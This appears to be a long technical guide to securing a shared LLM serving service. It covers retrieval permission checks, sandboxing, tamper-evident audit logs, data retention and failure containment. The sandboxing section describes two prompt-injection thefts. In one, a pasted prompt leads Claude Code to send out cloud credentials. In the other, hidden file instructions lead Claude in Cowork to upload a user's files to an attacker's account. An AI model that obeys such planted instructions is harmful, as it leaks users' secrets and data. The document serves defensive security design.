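A document search service shared by several tenants has to check permissions before a passage enters the prompt, on the assumption that the model may reveal anything in its context. When a document arrives, the service tags each passage with its owner. When somebody searches, the service checks whether that person may use the collection, then filters the individual passages. The tenants can share one model because it receives only passages that have passed both checks.

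The retrieval service has to check the permissions of the person who asked. If the orchestrator searches with its own account, which can read everything, a trainee could use the model to read a partner's files. The gateway's signed statement doesn't prevent this, because it identifies the firm and not the lawyer. The firm's identity system has to sign a second statement that names the lawyer, and the retrieval service has to verify it. A firm that advises two rival bidders would need this check even if it were the provider's only tenant.

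Arceo and Narsing tested their design in OGX, an open-source framework, with 300 documents from three invented tenants. In each configuration, they sent 300 queries that asked for another tenant's documents. Without the permission check, 98% to 100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden passage, and with the check none did. The check also blocked all 90 queries that contained prompt injections, because what a prompt asks for does not affect the check. The 98% is not an estimate of how often real systems leak, since the queries deliberately asked for forbidden documents and no check was in place to block them.

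The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search, mostly to confirm the user's identity, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer. Where the orchestrator runs matters more. Searches were also secure when it ran on the customer's computer and called the protected search, but a tampered copy of the orchestrator could have called an unprotected one. Moving the orchestrator to the server prevents this, but in the tests the move added about three seconds per request and roughly halved throughput under heavy load.

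The filter should run during the search, not afterwards. If the service finds the 25 most relevant passages from all tenants and then removes the forbidden ones, nothing leaks, but the search may return no passages at all. With this method, the share of relevant passages that the search returned in its top five fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000. If all 400 tenants in the example stored similar contracts, a list of 25 would include a passage from the law firm only about 6% of the time. Databases such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus can apply the filter during the search.

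The service has to run the same permission check on the conversation history at each turn, because passages from last week's search may still be there after a lawyer leaves a case. The design doesn't cover timing attacks, a compromised server, or facts that the model learned in training. It also can't stop a prompt injection in a document that the lawyer is allowed to read, such as the other side's contract.

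### Anthropic's three patterns

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it isolates the tools and code in three of its products and reported several failures. Willison (2026) called the account fantastic because sandbox makers rarely document their work thoroughly enough for others to know how far to trust it.

Claude Code, which writes and runs programs on a developer's computer, originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention as they received more requests. A person who approves requests all day is therefore a weak enforcement point. Anthropic added a sandbox that lets Claude work freely within limits, which reduced the number of requests by 84%.

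Anthropic also built a classifier that approves commands in the user's place. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so Anthropic uses it to supplement the sandbox rather than replace it.

| Product | Where the code runs | What it can reach | What the user has to judge | Start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Disposable container on Anthropic's servers | Files from one session | Nothing | Starting a container |
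| Claude Code | Sandbox on the developer's computer | Can read files, but changes only those in the workspace; no network by default | Commands that need an exception | Very little |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders that the user selects | Nothing | Booting a virtual machine |

The products differ mainly because they are meant for different users. A developer can usually tell what a command will do. Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic didn't expect the people using it to evaluate commands, so it gave them a fixed boundary instead of asking them a series of questions.

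Some early flaws in Claude Code arose because the program read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Those settings could include a command that ran automatically, so an attacker only had to get a developer to open the project. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

### Two thefts through the front door

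In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's defences by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 attempts.

Blocking the outbound connection or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach would have prevented the theft. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not have helped, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing.

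The second theft got past a working outbound filter. Someone outside Anthropic showed that a file in a Cowork user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's own file service. The filter allowed the upload because Cowork needs to connect to Anthropic's API to work. The files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account, although nothing had broken out of the virtual machine.

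Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy forwards a request to the API only if the request includes the token that the machine received for that session, so it rejects the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data themselves. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

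Anthropic had thought of its list of allowed addresses as a filter on destinations. It now recommends treating each entry as a grant of every function that anyone can reach at that address. An operator who allows a code-hosting site so that the sandbox can download software may also have allowed it to publish the law firm's contract there. Each entry should therefore specify three things:

- the address
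- the permitted functions, such as downloading from one folder
- the account or token that the request must use

Code that is only allowed to download can still leak data, because it can put a client's name in the address it requests. The example service would be safer if it copied approved Python packages to an internal server and gave the sandbox no internet access. The tool that fetches web pages can run separately and accept only addresses that the lawyer typed.

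In both thefts, data left by a route that the system permitted. Anthropic also observes that standard components, such as the virtual machine software, held up well, while its own outbound proxy failed. The later flaws in Docker Sandboxes and Vercel Sandbox also involved rules about where data could go, rather than the isolation of the code. A team with limited time for review should probably spend most of it on those rules.

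### What isolation takes away

Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start. If a virtual machine needed five seconds to boot and the example service opened ten sandboxes a second, the provider would have to keep about 50 ready or make users wait. A container starts faster but relies more on the host's operating system.

Isolation also limits what users can do. The claude.ai container can't access the files on a user's computer, and its workspace doesn't persist between sessions. Blocking the network prevents code from installing packages or checking live data.

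Cowork first ran everything in a virtual machine, including the program that directs Claude, so the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved that program outside but kept code execution inside, and judged that this had little effect on security. It also moved local tool connections outside, partly because some of them need to communicate with other software on the computer. An administrator now has to decide which of those tools to allow, as with any other program.

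Virtual machines also hide activity from the customer's own security team. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. This software can detect that Cowork's virtual machine is running, but not what happens inside it. Administrators can retrieve a record of events afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. A company that requires live monitoring of every computer may have to choose between weaker isolation and not using the product.

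## What to log, where, and how to keep the record trustworthy

When nobody can watch a crossing live, as with the inside of Cowork's virtual machine, investigators have only the record of it. Six of the eleven crossings on the example service's map have no audit point, or none controlled by the party worried about that crossing. More logging will fix this only if the records contain the right fields and an intruder can't rewrite them. Logging also creates a risk, because stealing a log of prompts may be easier than breaking into the engine.

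Traditional audits examine a system at one moment. Guo and Tomlinson consider that inadequate for an AI data centre, where models and data change constantly. They call for automatic, real-time logging wherever the system touches data. The logging also mustn't slow the accelerators, so the operator has to choose what to record.

### Audit points and their fields

| Audit point | Fields to record | Question |
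|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Request identifier, tenant, key's identifier, path, model, replica chosen, token counts, decision and reason | Who sent this, and why did the gateway accept it? |
| Scheduler | Request identifier, tenant, replica, first and last step, owner of any reused cache blocks | Whose data was in the same engine at the same time? |
| Key service | Machine, attested measurement, patch level, key released, rule applied | Which software received the key to the weights? |
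| Weight storage | Reader, version, bytes read, destination, approvers, restores from backup | Where is every copy of the weights? |
| Administrative actions | Person, device, command, target, reason, second approver | Who changed the system, and who agreed? |
| Tool calls | Request identifier, call number, user, tool, target, decision, session total | What did the model do, and on whose authority? |
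| Egress | Source, destination, account used, bytes, related request or job | What left, and does a known task explain it? |
| Stored conversations | Reader, case number, items opened or exported | Which staff read customers' text? |

Every record also needs a time, an outcome and the name of the component that wrote it. The log should include refused requests too, because a thief testing a stolen key produces mostly refusals.

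In the example, the scheduler forms batches too quickly to log each one in full. The 20 replicas run a combined 500 steps per second, with about 100 requests in each step. Logging every batch, at 16 bytes per request identifier, would produce 6.4 Mbit/s, more than three times the 2 Mbit/s that the weight enclave may send out. Logging one 200-byte record per request, with the request's first and last steps, would produce only 0.16 Mbit/s. An investigator can reconstruct any batch from these records if the engine also logs each time it pauses or resumes a request.

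Administrative commands can bypass the host's logs. Each server's motherboard has a small processor, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson note that it works independently of the operating system, on a separate management network, and can change firmware and start-up settings. The audit point for those commands therefore has to be on the management network. In the example, the data-centre company owns that network, so the provider needs a contract that gives it a copy of the records as they arrive.

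### Joining the records with one identifier

The gateway gives each request a random 128-bit identifier and includes it in the signed statement it sends to the engine. The scheduler, orchestrator, retrieval service and outbound proxy all copy the identifier into their records. Each tool call also gets a number, so the third call in a request has its own identifier. The gateway stores any identifier a tenant supplies in a separate field, because a dishonest tenant could otherwise reuse another tenant's identifier and mix up their request histories.

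Loading weights and installing software aren't tied to any one request, but investigators can link the records of these events to a request by replica and time. From the request, they can find the replica that served it, then the key service's record of that replica's measurement, and then the people who approved that version of the software.

Suppose an intruder controlled one replica from 14:02 to 14:31. The replica handled about 8,700 requests in those 29 minutes, but the intruder may also have read earlier prompts, since old prompts stay in a process's memory. The provider should therefore list every request the replica handled from its last restart, which the administrative log records, until 14:31. If the restart was a day before the intrusion, the list contains more than 432,000 requests. They come from about 20 tenants if the provider sends each tenant to a fixed replica, and probably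 from nearly all 400 if it doesn't. The provider should take the list from the gateway, because the intruder could have falsified the scheduler's records.

These records all belong to the provider, so the law firm has no audit point of its own. The gateway could end each answer with a signed receipt that contains the request identifier, the model's version, the token counts, and hashes of the prompt and answer. The receipt stops the provider from changing its account later and lets the firm check the bill, but it doesn't prove that the named model wrote the answer. Tokens that the customer never sees, such as hidden reasoning, are harder to check. Zhou and colleagues describe a system, CoIn, that begins to verify the number of hidden tokens, but it needs the provider's cooperation and can't show that the contracted model generated them.

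### Separating three kinds of record

Many systems write everything to one log. An engineer investigating a slow replica can then read the law firm's contract, and the company has to keep the contract as long as it keeps its security records. Using three separate stores avoids both problems. The retention periods below are reasonable starting points for the example, not legal advice.

| Record | Contents | Readers | Retention |
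|---|---|---|---|
| Operational logs | Response times, errors, queue lengths | On-call engineers, monitoring vendors | Two weeks |
| Security audit records | The fields listed above, without customers' text | Security team; outside auditors on request | One year |
| Conversation content | Prompts, answers, retrieved passages, tool results | Approved reviewers, one case at a time | None, or up to 30 days |

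Storage costs hardly affect the choice of how long to keep records. At 1 KB per request, a year of audit records is 3.2 TB. If the average prompt has 2,000 tokens, 30 days of conversations are 2.6 TB. The reason to delete conversations early is the harm a leak would do.

Retention periods can differ widely between one company's products. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a six-year default for transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' own machines, unless the customer's organisation has set another period. A customer who knows only Anthropic's better-known 30-day rule could easily miss this.

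An audit record sometimes has to identify a text without containing it, for instance to show later that nobody altered a stored prompt. An ordinary hash is risky. The other side in the law firm's negotiation has the same draft contract, so it could hash its own copy and look for a match in a stolen log. The gateway can instead record a *commitment*:

- commitment = H(random value, text)

The provider stores the random value with the conversation, and anyone who has both can check the text against the commitment in the audit log. When the provider deletes the conversation, it deletes the random value too, so no one can use the remaining commitment to confirm a guess about the text. This lets the provider keep a permanent audit record while still deleting the text on time.

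### Write-once storage under another team

An intruder can delete the log on a compromised machine, so each component should send its records within seconds to storage in a separate account. A team with no authority over the serving system should run that account. The component's credential lets it add records but not read, change or delete them. A retention lock prevents everyone, including that team's administrators, from deleting a record before its retention period ends.

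The provider also has to decide what happens if the log storage fails. The key service should not release the key to the model weights unless it can record the release, since such releases are rare and important. The gateway can keep serving requests and hold log records in memory for a few minutes, because otherwise an attacker could stop the whole service by disabling its log.

Write-once storage still requires trust in the team that runs it and the company that supplies it. A signed chain of hashes lets outsiders check for themselves whether the log has been altered.

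### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain links each record to everything before it, in the same way that vLLM computes its cache keys:

- first link = H(first record)
- each later link = H(previous link, next record)

Changing record 1,000 changes link 1,000 and every later link. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute all those links, and the new chain will look valid. The log's owner therefore has to regularly send the latest link to someone outside its control, who can detect that the new chain doesn't match the links they received.

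A chain is slow to check. To show that one record from the morning is still in the log, the owner has to supply all the later records or their hashes, up to the last link that the checker holds. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, put this at about 800 MB for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. Their tree-based design needed 3 KB. It builds on the Merkle tree, which works like this:

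1. The log hashes each record.
2. It hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash is left. This is the *root*.
3. It signs the root and sends it to outside witnesses.
4. To prove that a record is included, it supplies the record and the neighbouring hash at each level.
5. The checker recomputes the hashes up to the top and compares the result with the root.

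With four records, A to D, the proof for C consists of H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. The checker hashes C, combines it with H(D), combines the result with the combined hash of A and B, and should get the root hash. Nobody can substitute a different C without finding two texts with the same hash, which is infeasible with a good hash function.

Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. The example's 8.64 million daily records exceed the 8.39 million that fit under 23 levels, so the tree needs 24. An inclusion proof therefore contains at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes each. A tree for a whole year would have 3.15 billion records, and its proofs would need 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes. The provider could send a proof to any tenant that asks about a receipt, without revealing other tenants' records.

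With Crosby and Wallach's log, an auditor who kept only yesterday's root can use another short proof to check that today's version contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and the example has 100 requests a second, so speed isn't an obstacle even with several records per request.

A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the log and show two auditors different roots, and each auditor would find their own version consistent. The witnesses therefore have to compare the roots they receive, or all sign the same one. Records are also unprotected until a root that covers them has been sent out. With hourly roots, an intruder could alter up to 360,000 request records without contradicting anything a witness holds, and sending a root every minute reduces that number to 6,000.

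### Public logs of released software

The same structure can record which software a provider has released. Before installing a new version of the serving engine, the provider adds its hash to a public log. The key service and the customers' programs then reject any machine whose attested measurement isn't in the log. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, a user's device sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

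Without a public log, a provider could send one customer's requests to a special version that copies prompts, and the attestation would still be valid because the provider approved that version. With a public log, the provider would have to publish that version's hash where everyone could see it, though someone would still have to check the log. Weekly releases produce about 52 entries a year, so an unexplained extra entry should stand out, but a harmful change inside an ordinary release wouldn't.

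### Events that never reached the log

A Merkle tree proves only that nobody has changed or removed records since its root was published. The tree is still valid if a compromised engine never reported a request or reported the wrong tenant for it.

The provider can find some missing records by numbering each component's records in order and having idle components send a regular signal, so that a gap in the numbers or silence from a component triggers an alarm. It can find others by comparing the gateway's records with the engines', which is also the test for a bypassed gateway. To detect false entries, it needs a separate record from a source that the component can't influence.

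A passive optical splitter is a network tap that divides the light in a fibre and sends part of it to a recorder. Software on the sending machine can't turn it off. The obvious place for it is the link between the weight enclave and the gateway. The 2 Mbit/s cap limits outgoing traffic to 21.6 GB a day, so the recorder can capture all of it.

The recorder would then have its own copy of every answer, which is another target for thieves. To avoid this, it can keep only hashes of the traffic while the provider stores the traffic for an agreed time. An auditor later picks stretches of traffic at random, gets them from the provider, and compares their hashes with the recorder's. This doesn't suit customers whose content the provider has promised not to store, unless the customers hold it themselves.

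Random checks are good at finding widespread cheating. If a share *p* of the requests has false records and the auditor checks *n* requests, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

- 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.1% of the example's 8.64 million daily requests had false records, checking 3,000 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one record were false, the chance would be 0.03%. An auditor investigating a single suspected theft therefore has to choose which requests to check instead of sampling at random.

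A tap doesn't record what happens inside a machine or on cables that have no splitter, and the data-centre company controls the cables. If the traffic is encrypted, the record reveals only times, sizes and addresses unless the provider later supplies the session keys. A tap also can't distinguish a genuine answer from stolen data of the same length. To tell them apart, the provider still has to recompute answers, and the tap gives the checking server a record that the thief can't edit.

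### Logs as a target

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held over a million lines of logs, including users' chats, secret keys and details of internal systems. Visitors could also take full control of the database, so they could have altered the logs as well as read them. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

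The database stored chats, keys and routine operational data together, so one missing password exposed all three. This could have happened even if the engine and the model had no flaws.

Later cases have been smaller but similar, and the harm differed because of what each company had recorded beforehand. In November 2025, an attacker copied data about OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, an outside company that analysed use of OpenAI's website. The data included names and email addresses but no chats or API keys, because OpenAI hadn't sent those to Mixpanel. At NEAR AI in 2026, the logs contained two customers' API keys.

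A logging component should write only the fields on a short approved list. It can record an identifier for each API key instead of the key itself. Error messages need particular attention because a program that fails while processing a prompt may include the prompt in its error report. Desktop software such as LM Studio has also written prompts to its log by default.

Tenants can also attack a log through its contents. If the gateway writes a tenant's text directly into a plain-text log, the tenant can forge a record by including a line break followed by text that looks like a genuine one. Storing each value in its own labelled field prevents this. A company that uses a language model to search its logs also has to treat every field a tenant can influence as a possible prompt injection.

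### What zero retention leaves behind

Some customers avoid these risks with a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. The name suggests more than the agreements deliver. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Customers who get its approval can have their content excluded from those logs, with several exceptions:

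- If a classifier flags an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for human review.
- Encrypted keys and values from prompt caching may stay on the accelerator's machine for up to 24 hours.
- Features that need storage, such as uploaded files and saved conversations, keep data until someone deletes it.
- Outside tool servers follow their own policies.
- OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, with written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

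Anthropic likewise keeps its safety classifier results under such agreements, and may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse. The law firm should assume the provider still knows when the firm sent each request, how long it was and whether a classifier flagged it.

Without the text of past requests, investigators can miss an attack spread across many of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each looks like an isolated failure unless someone can compare them. For this reason, the company has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models since June 9, 2026, though it has exempted some customers while it develops an alternative. Its staff can't read the text by default. When an approved reviewer does, the access is recorded in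 a log that the reviewer can't change or suppress.

Customers disagreed about whether that was enough. According to Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, Palantir asked for irrevocable guarantees of zero retention, Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work, and Booz Allen barred its employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, thought the objections resembled early fears about cloud computing. He said logging is a fundamental part of security, and his company runs open models on its own machines for particularly sensitive work. Donald McFarlane, a board member of Xcape, argued that an AI provider should have the same duties as someone looking after another person's property, and may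 use the data only for the agreed purpose. But that principle doesn't settle the dispute, because the customer and the provider disagree about whether the agreed purpose includes searching for misuse.

### Keeping the evidence with the customer

Both companies have since tried to run detection without holding the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the conversations can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Software searches them for patterns, and the customer's staff review anything it finds. This suits a law firm, whose staff may be the only people allowed to read privileged documents.

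Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software runs at the cloud company and occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes. If it finds a problem, the customer receives the details, while Anthropic receives an alert but can't open the related conversations. The customer must still keep the data for 30 days, so "zero retention" here means that Anthropic doesn't keep it. An early version of the option was due on November 23, 2026.

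OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. Its older zero-retention checks looked at each exchange separately, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, but the new system also looks for patterns across related exchanges. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined signal, without the prompts or answers behind it.

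These systems leave the evidence with the customer, who may be the suspect. A dishonest customer, or someone with a stolen administrator password, could alter the stored conversations before anyone asks for them. To make tampering detectable, the provider could build a Merkle tree at the end of each day from commitments to the customer's conversations and keep only the root. It would learn nothing about the text, but if the customer later produced a conversation for an investigation, the provider could check that it was the original. The customer could still delete the conversation or refuse to produce it, and the contract would have to specify the consequences.

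### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court order can also override a retention policy. *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI over its use of their articles, and argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence. On May 13, 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments.

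The order didn't affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI didn't store their content. For everyone else, OpenAI could keep its promise to delete data after 30 days only if no court intervened in that time.

OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, but the company had to keep the data it had already saved. The dispute then moved to how much the publishers could see. In November, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The example service handles 20 million requests in less than two and a half days.

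Removing names doesn't necessarily make a conversation anonymous, because the terms of a contract can be enough to identify a law firm's client. A provider that wants to protect such documents from a future legal order has to avoid storing them or leave them with the customer, who can then contest any demand for them directly.

### What the rules require, and of whom

The law sometimes requires logs that a privacy-conscious provider would prefer not to keep. The main rules apply to different organisations, and none is a complete specification for a serving system.

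| Rule | Who must follow it | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | Applies from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Suppliers and professional users of those systems | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months | Same dates |
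| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Protect the weights against named kinds of attacker; record where copies are | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| NIST SP 800-53, audit controls | US federal agencies, and contractors whose contracts include it | Choose, record, review and protect audit events | In force |

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* applies first to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and later to AI in certain products under Annex I, such as lifts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on July 24, 2026, amended the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the delay applies to all the requirements and obligations in the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, including the six-month retention rules.

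Article 12 sets out the purposes of the logs, but it specifies their fields only for remote biometric identification. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* reproduces the three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the supplier monitor it after sale, and helping its users monitor its operation. The Act doesn't give general permission to store every prompt, because data protection law still applies to any personal data in the logs, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

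The example provider's general text service isn't a high-risk system merely because it runs a large model, and the law firm's contract reviews probably aren't one either. But a tenant that uses the service to build a product that ranks job applicants would probably have the duties in Article 12. It would need the provider's request identifiers and model versions to make its own logs useful.

The code of practice deals more directly with weight security. Signatories state which attackers they intend to stop, keep a register of the devices and locations that store the weights, and check at least every six months who has access. They also keep serious-incident documentation for at least five years. The register corresponds to the weight-storage audit point, but the code doesn't prescribe a log format or tamper-evident storage.

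NIST's controls are the most specific about log records. Each record should show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. For systems whose failure would have a severe impact, the standard set of controls also includes cryptographic protection of the records and a copy on a physically separate system. NIST lists write-once media as an option, but none of the standard sets requires it.

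Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations, including the AI Act and NIST's guidance on AI risk. None requires a provider to let customers verify which model processed a request or how many tokens they should pay for. The signed receipts for the law firm would therefore be voluntary, and customers who want them will have to ask for them in their contracts.

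## Limiting the damage of a failure and testing the boundaries

A component's blast radius is everything an attacker or a fault can reach once that component has failed. The provider can estimate in advance how many tenants are within the blast radius of each component on its map, and change the design if the number is too high. After an intrusion, audit records let investigators find out which tenants the intruder reached.

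### The blast radius of one replica

Suppose an attacker has captured one of the example's 20 replicas, and the gateway sends each request to a replica at random. Each request has a 95% chance of going to one of the other 19. For a tenant that sends *n* requests:

- chance of missing the captured replica every time = 0.95ⁿ

A tenant that sends 200 requests has about a 0.004% chance of avoiding the captured replica. The average tenant sends a request every four seconds, so it reaches 200 in just over 13 minutes. By then the attacker has probably seen at least one request from nearly all 400 tenants. Only very light users are likely to escape. A tenant that sends ten requests a day has a 60% chance of avoiding the replica on any given day.

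With fixed routing, an attacker who compromises a replica sees only about 20 tenants' traffic, but sees all of it. The replica handles 5% of total traffic with or without fixed routing. For confidential documents, it is usually better to expose fewer tenants, even if each is exposed more fully, because even one leaked contract can do serious damage.

However, fixed routing is only a setting in the gateway. An attacker who compromises the gateway, or moves from one replica to another, can reach other tenants. Fixed routing also doesn't protect the weights, since every replica has a full copy.

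### What cells cost

A cell is a self-contained copy of the service that handles a fixed group of tenants. The example provider could build four cells with no network connections between them. Each cell would have 100 tenants, five replicas, and its own gateway and log collector. An attacker who took over one entire cell would reach 100 tenants instead of 400.

Cells need more spare capacity because they can't lend replicas to each other. Twenty replicas exactly cover the example's average demand. Suppose that each tenant's demand varies independently, with a standard deviation equal to its average, and that the provider wants each cell to handle demand two standard deviations above average even after losing one replica. Rounding up to whole replicas gives these totals:

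| Cells | Tenants in each | Replicas needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 23 |
| 2 | 200 | 26 |
| 4 | 100 | 28 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 |

Four cells need 22% more hardware than a single pool, which seems reasonable for reducing the blast radius by three-quarters. Twenty cells need 2.6 times as much as a single pool. Real tenants are often busy at the same hours, so a single pool would need more spare capacity than the table shows, and the relative hardware overhead of cells would be somewhat lower.

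The provider can also choose which tenants share a cell. New accounts that it has barely checked could go in one cell, away from the law firm.

### Parts that defeat the cells

Anything that all four cells depend on has a blast radius of 400 tenants, however well the cells are separated. The most likely examples are:

- **The deployment system.** If it installs a faulty or malicious update everywhere at once, all the cells fail together. It should update one cell, wait long enough for problems to appear, and then continue. Each cell should also accept updates only through its own credential.
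- **The key service.** An attacker who controls it can approve malicious software in every cell. Each cell can have its own instance, with its own list of approved measurements.
- **The router in front of the cells.** If it decrypts requests to decide where they go, it can read everyone's prompts. Giving each cell its own web address avoids this, because the tenant's program then connects directly to the right gateway.
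- **Administrators' accounts.** One account that works in all four cells connects them again.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists retiring shared internal services among the measures the company took that year to strengthen its defences.

### How a routing fault spread at Anthropic

A fault can spread through a service without any attacker. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on August 5. Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for the upcoming one-million-token context, and users got worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

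About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. By the same calculation as for the captured replica, even if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of meeting the fault if the system had routed each one independently. But the routing was "sticky", so after one message was misrouted, the user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server. As with fixed routing, that probably spared some users and made the problem worse for others.

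The error also reached the cloud platforms that offer Claude, but it affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Separate deployments may have limited the damage somewhat, as cells would.

Two more bugs appeared in late August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic tests changes on a small group of servers first, but its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, including those needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic began deploying a fix for the routing error on September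 4, 30 days after the error began, and finished on every platform two weeks later.

Engineers can detect a routing error without reading any text, so weakening the privacy controls would be a poor remedy. If the gateway records the length of each request and the type of server that handled it, engineers can count the requests that went to the wrong type. The provider can also send fixed test prompts to every replica and compare the answers. Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

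### Refusing or continuing when a control fails

A provider has to decide in advance whether to refuse or allow requests when a security control stops working. Refusing them protects data, but an attacker can then stop the service by disabling the control. Allowing them avoids an outage, but the same attack would let the attacker past the control. The right choice depends on what each boundary crossing could expose.

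| Control that is down | Effect of refusing | Risk of continuing | Choice for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy service, for text requests | All tenants lose service | Cancelled keys keep working | Reuse decisions for up to five minutes, then refuse |
| Policy service, for tool calls | The model can't search files or run code | The model reads files the user may not see | Refuse at once |
| Key service | Replicas can't restart | Unapproved software gets the weights | Refuse to release keys; leave running replicas alone |
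| Audit log, for text requests | All tenants lose service | An intruder leaves no record | Hold records at the gateway for a few minutes, then refuse |
| Audit log, for administrators and key releases | Staff can't make changes | Someone copies weights without a trace | Refuse, except through an emergency procedure with its own record |

Reusing old access decisions breaks the rule of complete mediation, so the provider should keep the reuse period short and treat it as the longest time a stolen key can still work during an outage.

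Refusing to release keys reduces capacity gradually, as replicas restart. If each replica restarts once a day on average, a six-hour outage of the key service would leave about five of the 20 replicas waiting for their weights. A second key service helps, provided it has the same list of approved software.

### Removing a captured replica

Operators normally *drain* a replica before maintenance, which means sending it no new requests and letting it finish the ones in progress. An average answer in the example takes 20 seconds and the longest permitted one takes more than five minutes. That is too long to leave an attacker with access to customers' prompts. If the provider suspects an intrusion, it should instead:

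1. Cut the replica's network connections immediately. About 100 answers stop halfway, and the gateway can send those requests to other replicas.
2. Revoke the replica's certificate and tell every other component to reject it. Waiting for a one-hour certificate to expire could give the attacker most of an hour.
3. Copy the memory if investigators need it, and keep the copy inside the weight enclave.
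4. Turn off the power to clear the host's and accelerators' memory, then erase any local disks. Some engines save KV cache blocks to disk, and those survive a restart.
5. Reinstall approved firmware and software, and require a new attestation before the key service releases the weights' key.
6. Replace every credential that the replica could read.

None of this recovers weights that an attacker has already copied. Changing the encryption key protects only the stored file.

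When an update causes the problem, the provider can return to the previous version (a *rollback*), even if nobody understands the fault yet. In September 2025, Anthropic rolled back one change to Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers had failed to reproduce the suspected bug in that model. But rollback conflicts with removing old software from the key service's approved list. The example provider could keep one previous version on the list and remove it as soon as anyone finds a serious security flaw in it.

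Failover, which moves work to a standby component, can bypass checks that the main component performs. A load balancer might send requests straight to the engines when the gateway is down, or a standby gateway might still have outdated rules. Moving tenants out of a failed cell is also risky, because if a malicious request brought the cell down, its sender could bring down the new cell too. The provider should find out why a cell failed before moving its tenants.

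### A test programme

The map, the cells and the failure rules describe how the service should behave, and tests show whether it does. The time limits here are starting points for the example service.

| Test | Method | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
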